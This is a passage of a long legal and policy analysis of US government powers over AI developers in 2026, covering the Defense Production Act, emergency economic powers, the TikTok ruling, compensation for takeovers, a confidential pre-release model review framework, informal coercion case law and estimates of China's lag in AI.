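The DPA requires an order to be "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", a test presidents can easily meet. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of national defence, which now includes protecting critical infrastructure. In 2026 the administration has used the Act mainly to spend money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists a gas pipeline, power lines and coal plants among the beneficiaries. A model that can break into banks surely falls within national defence if a pipeline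 to New York does.

Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the president several powers, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. The least controversial is the priority order, which moves the government to the front of a supplier's queue. The Pentagon regularly uses these orders, including for software. It could use one to get Claude before other customers, but it would get the same version they do.

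Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract. A separate allocation power lets him direct where materials, services and facilities go, "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge, found that officials had barely used it since Korea, so courts have had few chances to set its limits.

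Hegseth wanted Claude without Anthropic's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government could have argued that it was asking for the same model on different terms, which the words "upon such conditions" seem to allow. Anthropic could have replied that the restrictions were part of what it sold. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought neither side had "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power favoured the government.

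Anthropic's argument would also have been weaker because the company gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers and offered to loosen them further. A term that varies by customer looks more like a condition of sale than part of the product.

An order to retrain Claude would have been much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, again unless Commerce directs otherwise. Some federal agencies believe they can compel companies to make new things, but Baker argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power. The government could point to the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item.

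The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that fills gaps in courts' powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused the request, saying the government wanted an authority that Congress had chosen not to grant. The government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, because that law expressly allows some compulsion.

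Hegseth never tested any of this. Lawfare reported that by the deadline the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat in favour of the supply-chain designation and the government-wide ban. The two approaches were hard to reconcile, because a DPA order would have treated Anthropic as essential to national defence, while the designation treated it as a danger. Judge Lin later cited the DPA threat as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

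The threat could have worked without an order. Rozenshtein thought Anthropic would most likely have responded to an order by complying under protest, because disobedience carries criminal penalties, and asking a judge for a temporary restraining order within days. A company with less money or a weaker commitment to its restrictions might have signed the contract instead. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, objected on these grounds. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Warren said Congress had not passed the Act to give officials "tools to extort American companies".

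Using the DPA to stop a model would be stranger still, since Congress wrote it to get things made. The government's best route would be to allocate all of a model's capacity to itself, leaving none for the public. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), before controlling a material's distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he "had many other vendors to choose from", which would make scarcity difficult to prove. An official who wanted nobody to use the model would also struggle to explain what defence need the allocation served.

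Section 705 of the DPA lets officials obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Biden administration has already used it to make AI developers report on their training of powerful models, their protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. Critics objected that the Act was about production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI thought that objection legally dubious, and it is weak against a request for information, though it would be much stronger against an order to withdraw a product.

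### An Act due to expire

Most of the DPA will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. A stopgap funding law moved the date from September 30 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). As of November 30, Congress had still not agreed on another stopgap, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). The White House had reportedly suggested one lasting until March 31, while some Democrats preferred February.

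A lapse would matter because the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists only a few provisions as permanent, and the powers to compel contracts and demand information are not among them. But Congress usually renews the Act eventually. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025.

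A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 and let a president use the priority power only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public-health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The change would have made Hegseth's threat harder to carry out that week, though a president could meet the new condition by declaring an emergency.

The current Act does not let the government seize a company. The original Act let it requisition property, but in the steel case Truman's lawyers complained that the procedure was slow. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let this power expire in 1953, along with the powers to set prices and settle labour disputes.

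### Emergency powers aimed at foreign threats

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for most American economic sanctions. To use it, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president can then block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Treasury has used these powers to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. The Treasury would therefore not need to prove that using a model remotely is an export in order to restrict it.

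The Treasury could therefore forbid Anthropic from serving named Chinese companies or a whole sanctioned country. It could stop Anthropic from serving American customers only if there were a foreign interest in the company or its property. The government might point to foreign shareholders, but that argument would expose almost every large American company to closure. In February 2026, the Supreme Court rejected another broad reading of IEEPA when it struck down the core of the tariffs that Trump had imposed under the law.

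IEEPA also has an exemption, the Berman Amendment, that stops presidents from using the law to block "informational materials" such as books and films. A developer could argue that a model's answers are information. The government could reply that the exemption protects only materials that already exist, while a model generates its answers on request. Nobody knows which argument would win, but federal judges have enforced the exemption before. They blocked Trump's 2020 attempt to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok under IEEPA, partly because the ban would have cut off informational materials.

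Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019, uses IEEPA to protect American communications and computer systems from foreign adversaries. In 2024, the Commerce Department used the resulting rules to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The rules might also support a ban on a Chinese AI service in the United States. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, they fit the June dispute badly because the order concerns technology coming into the country and requires officials to identify a foreign adversary. Anthropic is American, and the government was worried about its models going abroad.

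Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to letting the government switch off AI systems directly. It lets a president who has proclaimed a war or national emergency close radio stations and take control of certain devices. The Institute for Law & AI says those devices might include computers and servers, but thinks the government is unlikely to use the power for AI. Congress was concerned with transmitters that could guide enemy aircraft, so a judge would have to believe that it also meant to let presidents shut down data centres, and that this power went unnoticed for decades.

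### Patents, chips and clearances

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency decides that publishing it would harm national security. The order normally lasts a year, and officials can renew it. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the patent and go to prison, but one who obeys can claim compensation. The law works through patent applications, so a developer can usually avoid it by not applying, and developers already keep their weights and training methods as trade secrets. Even if a secrecy order stopped a company from publishing a new training technique, the company could still sell answers from a model that used it.

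Control over computing power would do more harm. Chips are scarce, and the DPA's allocation power covers facilities and services as well as materials, so officials could make a chipmaker or a cloud company serve defence customers first. A developer that rents its computers would then have less capacity for training, even without receiving an order itself. The government would need a real defence use for the capacity. If officials took it and left it idle, the developer could argue that they had used a supply law to punish it. Because training takes months, this method would delay a future model long before it stopped one already on sale.

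Officials have the most discretion over security clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the executive branch decides whom to trust with secrets, and judges have been very reluctant to review such decisions since. If Anthropic lost its clearance, it would lose classified work, but it could still sell Claude to customers such as hospitals.

A company with a defence contract may find it hard to leave. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, explains that standard defence contracts require the supplier to "proceed diligently with performance" during a dispute and to comply with the contracting officer's decisions. He thinks Google probably could not have stopped work on Project Maven, its drone-imagery contract with the Pentagon, even with grounds for claiming a breach. A company that stops anyway damages the performance record that officials consult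 when awarding future contracts. The government can therefore compel work without emergency powers, but only work the company agreed to do, so the clause would not have let Hegseth add "any lawful use" to a contract that prohibited some uses.

### TikTok and foreign control

After the 2020 ban failed, Congress passed a law in 2024 that named TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance. According to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the law would make it illegal for companies in the United States to help distribute, maintain or update the app unless its American operation was "severed from Chinese control". The law worked mainly through app stores and hosting companies. A similar law could stop an AI model by forbidding cloud companies to run it.

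The justices upheld the law unanimously. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*, they treated it as a law about corporate control rather than speech. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown* (2025) quotes their reasons for allowing Congress to single out one company, including its "scale and susceptibility to foreign adversary control" and the sensitive data it collected.

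Congress's involvement helped the government because the president no longer had to fit a ban into IEEPA or get round the Berman Amendment. The judges were also reviewing a judgement that Congress shared with the executive, not one official's decision. The president now had Congress's authorisation, which is when presidential power is greatest in Justice Jackson's scheme.

The ruling would give less support to a law closing an American developer. TikTok could stay open through a sale that ended Chinese control, which the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) calls a "qualified divestiture". Anthropic has no Chinese parent to sell it, so Congress would need a different ground, such as a dangerous capability, and a different way for the company to comply, such as passing a test. A law that named Anthropic and gave it no way to comply would look much more like punishment.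 The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular party without trial. TikTok argued that the law against it was a bill of attainder, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed, partly because the company could avoid the ban by changing owners.

Even a valid statute depends on the president's willingness to enforce it. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) recounts that TikTok went offline in the United States in January 2025 and came back almost at once. Trump had promised not to enforce the ban immediately, and he repeatedly postponed it after taking office.

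### A presidential order with no statute

Suppose a president announces that an American developer threatens national security and orders it to stop all training and sales. The order cites only the president's constitutional powers. The company is privately owned, has no foreign parent and has broken no law.

The company's first advantage is that it could disobey without committing a crime, since only Congress can create federal crimes. Breaking a DPA order or an export rule can lead to prosecution, but this order carries no penalty. To enforce it, the president would have to send officers to the company's buildings or persuade its cloud suppliers to cut it off. The suppliers might agree, because they have government contracts to protect.

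The company would ask a judge to stop the officials carrying out the order. The government would probably argue that the case falls in Jackson's "zone of twilight", because no statute forbids a president from closing an AI company, and AI may threaten the country in ways Congress has not yet considered. It would add that a commander in chief does not have to wait for Congress to vote before responding to an attack.

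The company would answer that Congress has not been silent. It has passed several laws, each with conditions, for controlling industry and technology in an emergency, and the president has used none of them. In 1950 it gave presidents a power to requisition property, then let it lapse three years later. A bill to let the government order AI shutdowns was before Congress in 2026, so legislators evidently thought the power was theirs to give. These facts help the company less than those in the steel case, where Congress had considered and voted down a seizure power. A judge could still conclude that the president was bypassing Congress, which would put the order in the category where Jackson considered presidential power weakest.

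The president might lose even in what Jackson called the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The steel mills were making steel for weapons during the Korean War, and the Court still held that seizing them to keep them running was a matter for Congress. Jackson wrote that a president is not "Commander-in-Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". Permanently closing an AI company would go further than the steel seizure, which put the mills under temporary government supervision and left their managers in place.

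The failure of Anthropic's argument about the limits of Trump's power would not help the government much here. Lin was considering an order about which products federal agencies use. A president has some authority over agencies, but none of that kind over a private company's sales to a hospital. The precedent that hurt Anthropic also concerned claims that a president had misread a statute. The Supreme Court has distinguished such claims from the steel case, in which the president relied on no statute. A president who cites a weak statute may therefore be harder to challenge on constitutional grounds than one who cites none, though the company could still sue the department that carried out the order.

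Most likely, a trial judge would block the order within days or weeks and the higher courts would agree. An emergency could change this. If a model were attacking power stations and its developer refused to stop it, few judges would order officials to reconnect the servers the same day. But those judges would be allowing a response to an attack, and the government would have a much weaker case for keeping the company closed a month later.

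A court victory might also come too late. The Supreme Court ruled in the steel case eight weeks after the seizure. A steel mill can restart after that long, but an AI developer might by then have lost its customers to a rival and its researchers to other jobs.

### Paying for a takeover

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation", which normally means market value. If officials took over a developer or its weights, the owners would have a strong claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. A temporary takeover also counts as a taking. In 1943 the government took possession of the Pewee Coal Company's mine to avert a strike, and the Supreme Court later made it pay for losses during its period of control.

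Nationalizing a leading AI developer would be extremely expensive. In June, Insurance Journal (2026) put Anthropic's value at more than $900 billion. The Pentagon's total DPA request for the 2027 budget was about $30.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, and it planned to use that money for other purposes. A president who wanted to nationalize a leading developer lawfully would therefore need Congress to provide both the power and the funds. Buying a minority stake from a willing company would be far easier. Presidents can already use the DPA for some of these investments, which the House bill would limit.

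Paying the owner does not make an unauthorized seizure lawful. In the steel case, Justice Black noted that earlier decisions cast doubt on whether owners could recover money when officials had taken their property illegally. That doubt was one reason to stop the seizure at once instead of leaving the companies to sue for payment later.

The government may not have to compensate a company it closes. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to shut so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court refused them compensation because the government had not taken over the mines or used them. Courts now look more closely at how much an owner has lost and what it could reasonably have expected, so a closed AI developer could argue for compensation. But a government that wanted to stop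 a company's work would still have a financial reason to close it instead of taking it over and running it.

### Using several powers at once

None of these laws clearly lets a president close an American AI company, but that may offer limited reassurance because officials can use several of them at once. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says it is an overstatement to call AI ungovernable, because several existing laws already give agencies tools to regulate it.

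If a developer refused to withdraw a model, Commerce could require a licence for foreign users, which might take the model offline for everyone, as it did in June. The Pentagon could exclude the company from its supply chain and withdraw its clearance. Officials could demand the company's internal test results under section 705 and give defence customers priority access to its cloud supplier's chips. Each order would have some statutory basis, and the company might have to challenge them in different courts under different standards. It could win most of those cases and still run short of customers, computing power and cash before the last ruling.

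The events of 2026 make this plausible. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the DPA and a supply-chain designation at the same meeting, and Commerce used export controls against the company less than four months later. Insurance Journal reported in June that the government was now willing to use "extraordinary powers to compel AI developers to do its bidding". Baker has written of the DPA that having a power available is sometimes enough to get a result.

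Using many laws together can put pressure on a company, but it does not create a legal power that none of the statutes contains. Truman's lawyers argued that the "aggregate" of his constitutional powers gave him the right to seize the mills, and the Court disagreed. Using many laws against one company also gives it evidence to use in court, as Lin's reliance on the DPA threat shows. Her final ruling came six months after the threat. Anthropic could afford to wait that long, but a developer that was running out of money might have accepted the government's terms in the first week.

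## Whether voluntary review of new models works as a licence

Officials don't need any of these laws if a company does what they ask. On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The White House calls this review voluntary, but critics say it works as a licence because a developer that refuses risks an order like the one Anthropic received.

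### What the executive order provides

In section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave several departments sixty days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and deciding when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. The departments also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a company could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

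The 30 days come before the model's release to trusted partners, rather than before its public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the partners may have the model before the public does. If the developer agreed, the model could stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely.

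The main basis for calling the scheme voluntary is section 3(c), which provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but section 5 expressly preserves the powers they have under other laws. Commerce based its letter to Anthropic on export-control law, so the letter did not breach the order. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue officials for ignoring section 3(c).

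### From medicine-style approval to a 30-day review

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, officials began to discuss reviewing models before release. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives about Mythos. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, suggested approving models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. That would have been a full licence, since a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the agency approves it.

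The Office of the National Cyber Director discussed a narrower idea, which was to require the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). On May 5, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CSIS notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also had agreements, so five of the largest developers had agreed to government testing before Trump signed anything.

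Trump was due to sign an order on May 21, with technology executives present, but called it off at the last minute. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published the draft, which would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Politico, as summarized by Gizmodo, reported that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had also taken the industry's objections to Trump the night before. He argued that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

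By contrast, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and more than sixty other conservative leaders urged Trump to sign the order and called for more government oversight of "potentially dangerous" models.

The main change in the version Trump signed on June 2 was to shorten the period from 90 days to 30. CSIS thinks this was probably a compromise between officials worried about cyberattacks and those more sympathetic to the industry. The shorter period matters a lot to developers because rivals can catch up within months. But it does not address Sacks's fear that the review would become compulsory. Section 3(c) was already in the draft in the same words, so it evidently had not settled that fear in May.

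### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, before the framework was ready, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information summarized in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

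OpenAI began the limited release on June 26. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that around twenty organizations had been approved and that OpenAI did not name them. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), confirmed that the government had asked for the limit. It was more careful than Altman had been about who chose the partners, saying that OpenAI had shared their participation with the government, not that officials had approved them. OpenAI also said that the most capable version, Sol, had not reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

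The government's testing body, CAISI, then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. A White House official disputed this account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

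That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation. The company said it did not want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It accepted the limit as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". But if the decision had been OpenAI's alone, the fastest way to make the model broadly available would have been to release it. OpenAI must have expected some harm from refusing, such as an order, a worse relationship with officials or less influence over the framework they were still writing. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline at the time, so an order was a realistic possibility.

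### The unpublished August framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework by its deadline but would not disclose its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials went over it with companies the next day. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present and reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement. The AI Now Institute also lists Microsoft as a participant. But the White House announced no agreements after the meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it is unclear what the companies committed to.

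People briefed on the meetings described some of the terms to reporters, mainly in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. It has no clear definition of either condition.
- Officials want a version as close as possible to the one the company will release.
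- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on access by the company's own employees.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- Models with public weights are exempt, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release.

The limit on employees' use of an unreleased model could hurt a developer more than the delay. AI companies use these models in their own work, so a strict limit would take a tool away from their engineers for up to a month. The limit does have a security reason, because OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in the summer involved an unreleased model.

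The exemption for public weights makes the framework an odd sort of licence, since a developer can avoid it by releasing its model's weights publicly. Not all developers of such models welcome the exemption, and Nolan reports that some expect customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of groups from the left and right that wants the White House to publish the framework.

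Even the participants may not know the rules well. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had shown companies the final document but had not let them copy or photograph it, so the companies were relying largely on memory. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling the industry, "you know what I mean". Companies still had questions about how to start a review and who would see their models. The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model caused before its release.

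Some of the secrecy is sensible. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and foreign intelligence services could learn what worries the agency. But publishing the timetable and the names of the reviewing offices would reveal much less. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter federal rules, objected that if only technology companies know the rulebook, "it doesn't work".

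The administration also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carry out the June 2 order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

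### Releases after the framework

OpenAI has said the most about going through the review. In early September Altman confirmed that officials had examined GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the company's critical level for cyber risk. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he called the review productive and voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI gave Astra first to organizations in its programme for trusted users and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days". It limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

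Astra was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 by OpenAI's own measure, yet its first restricted stage was due to last days, compared with nearly two weeks for GPT-5.6. One explanation is that the framework worked as its designers hoped, by moving the government's questions to before launch. OpenAI also withheld Astra's strongest abilities from most users, which may have left officials with less to ask for.

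Later that month OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company itself had decided the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Developers sometimes delay models for their own reasons, so a late or limited release alone is not evidence of government pressure.

Much less is public about other developers. Anthropic promised officials early access to its most significant models when it settled the June dispute, so it is participating partly in exchange for getting Fable 5 back. Google, Microsoft and xAI had testing agreements from May. Without reports from CAISI or a published framework, outsiders cannot tell which of these developers' autumn models officials reviewed or whether officials asked for any limits.

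### Why companies agree

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress makes the fullest argument that the scheme is a licence in practice. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but points out that the government now sets secret standards, helps decide who gets a model early and has shown that it can take a model off the market. He sees Commerce's use of export controls against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer. Kessler, the head of BIS, came close to saying so in July, when he reminded companies of the tools the bureau could use if they did not volunteer their models.

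People with different politics concluded that the voluntary review works as a licence. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, predicted when Trump signed the order that it would become an involuntary licence, and wrote in Hyperdimensional in late June that he had been right. An AI executive told Politico that the result was "a de facto European-style licensing regime", according to The Next Web (2026). PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, calling it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

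In one respect, the scheme is worse for developers than a licence would be. A licence applicant normally has published criteria to meet and can appeal a refusal, whereas a company that officials ask to wait has no published criteria and no decision to appeal.

The case against treating voluntary review as a licence is that developers were already cooperating before June 12. Five had testing agreements by early May. OpenAI's George Osborne told CNBC that the company would join the new framework in the week Trump signed the order, according to *OpenAI Agrees To Let The Government Test Its AI Before Release*. Commerce had not yet used export controls against a model, so fear of such controls cannot fully explain this cooperation. However, the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic by then, which may have made other developers more cooperative. CSIS expected Trump's order to make little practical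 difference, because it mostly extended existing testing to more agencies.

Developers also benefit from voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists closer security cooperation with defence and civilian agencies as a possible benefit, and more probing questions about a model's design and training data as a risk. Just Security's more cynical essay argues that leading companies can use the review to borrow the government's authority, help write the rules and keep out smaller competitors. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for compulsory evaluations, which suggests that it does not see testing as a burden forced on it.

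The evidence that companies cooperate willingly is mostly about testing, while the best evidence of pressure is about who may use a model afterwards. OpenAI wanted government testing but said publicly that it did not want the limit on who could use GPT-5.6. The testing therefore seems largely voluntary, and the limit seems close to a temporary licence.

### What happens to a company that declines

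No developer has publicly refused review under the August framework, so there has been no public test of whether the review is voluntary. The nearest cases both involve Anthropic and happened before the framework existed. The White House says it threatened to use export controls after Anthropic widened access to Mythos, and the June order came the same day Anthropic argued against withdrawing Fable 5.

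Other developers could reasonably conclude that resisting a request about who gets a model is risky. But Anthropic had not refused to let officials test its models, and it says they had approved Fable 5. In June, officials also had a specific worry, Amazon's jailbreak. They would not necessarily have such a worry about a company that simply did not share its model before launch.

A better test would come if a developer with a model about as capable as GPT-5.6 declined the review, or took part and then ignored a request to limit its customers. If officials still let it sell the model, the scheme would be voluntary in practice. If Commerce sent an export-control letter within days without new evidence of danger, the critics would be right that the review works as a licence. The result would be harder to interpret if officials said they had new evidence but kept it secret, as they did in June.

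A company has little reason to find out what would happen if it refused review. It loses at most a few weeks by cooperating, whereas an order could take its best model off the market for as long as officials choose.

### The law on informal coercion

Courts have dealt with officials who secure compliance without issuing orders. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from indecent reading. It could recommend prosecutions but could not ban a book or fine anyone. It sent a wholesale distributor lists of books and magazines it considered objectionable, thanked him for his cooperation and reminded him of its power to recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what he had done about the list, and the distributor stopped selling the books.

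In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission had violated the Constitution by pressuring a distributor to stop selling certain books. The state argued that the commission only gave advice, which the distributor was free to ignore. The justices looked at how the system worked in practice and concluded that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

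The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated breaches of insurance law if they stopped doing business with gun groups such as the National Rifle Association (NRA). The justices ruled unanimously that the NRA could pursue its claim. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use threats against third parties to punish or suppress its views. Judges distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

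The evidence about the GPT-5.6 request is mixed on these points. The two White House offices that made the request do not issue export orders, although the Commerce Department had issued one two weeks earlier. Altman's remark about the government approving customers suggests that he did not regard the request as mere advice. But nobody has reported an explicit threat, and the request's exact wording is not public.

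OpenAI would also have to show that the government was interfering with speech. *Bantam Books* was about books, and the NRA said Vullo was punishing its advocacy of gun rights. Officials asked OpenAI to limit a model because they feared cyberattacks, and a judge might see that as an ordinary safety request about a powerful tool. OpenAI's claim would be much stronger if officials had required it to change the model's answers about politics before releasing it.

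A company could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act without making a free-speech claim, but the Act generally allows challenges only to an agency's final decisions. A request to wait may not count as one. If the White House maintains that no permission is required, its lawyers can argue that there is no decision for a judge to cancel.

Even a developer with a good case has strong reasons not to sue. It will need the same officials' cooperation for its next model, and perhaps for government contracts. OpenAI's restriction lasted thirteen days, less time than Judge Lin took to issue her first injunction for Anthropic. A lawsuit might also provoke officials to replace the informal request with a formal order. Anthropic sued the Pentagon only after Hegseth had signed the designations, and it did not sue over the June export order.

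In both Supreme Court cases, the plaintiffs were third parties who lost business relationships after officials pressed other companies. The Rhode Island distributor obeyed, and the publishers whose books he dropped sued. Insurers cut their ties with the NRA, and the NRA sued. The equivalent here would be a customer that could not get GPT-5.6 because the customer was not on the approved list.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) would be a further obstacle for such a customer. In that case, officials had urged social-media companies to remove posts, and the Supreme Court dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs could not show that the officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had probably caused the harm they complained of. OpenAI's customers would have better evidence, since the company said publicly that it limited the release at the government's request. But OpenAI did not name the organizations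 it had chosen, and a customer left out of the release might never learn whether officials had turned it down or OpenAI had never proposed it.

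## How the lead over China is weighed

People on both sides of these disputes say they want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. In May, David Sacks cited that goal in opposing government review of new models, which he thought would slow American developers. A few weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the June order partly by the risk that Chinese military intelligence would use Anthropic's models.

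Officials invoked competition with China throughout. According to CSIS, the review period was cut from 90 days to 30 probably because people in the administration feared that regulation would threaten the American lead. The June 2 executive order opens by crediting American leadership partly to a refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". On June 18, with Fable 5 still offline, President Trump said the United States was beating China. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he reportedly cited Anthropic's progress and a new assessment of the diversion risk, not lost ground to China.

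None of these statements quantifies the lead or how much a suspension would shrink it, though both can be roughly measured.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The most recent estimate is from Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which covers models whose weights anyone can download. For each model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows every day until someone releases a better open model.

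Other methods give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January, similar to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November, the writer Dan Wang says American laboratories lead by six to nine months.

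The measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to a well-known test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be closer to the truth. Raschka also points out that laboratories may reach a score internally before they release anything. Estimates of how far China is behind range from two to ten months, and most fall between three and seven.

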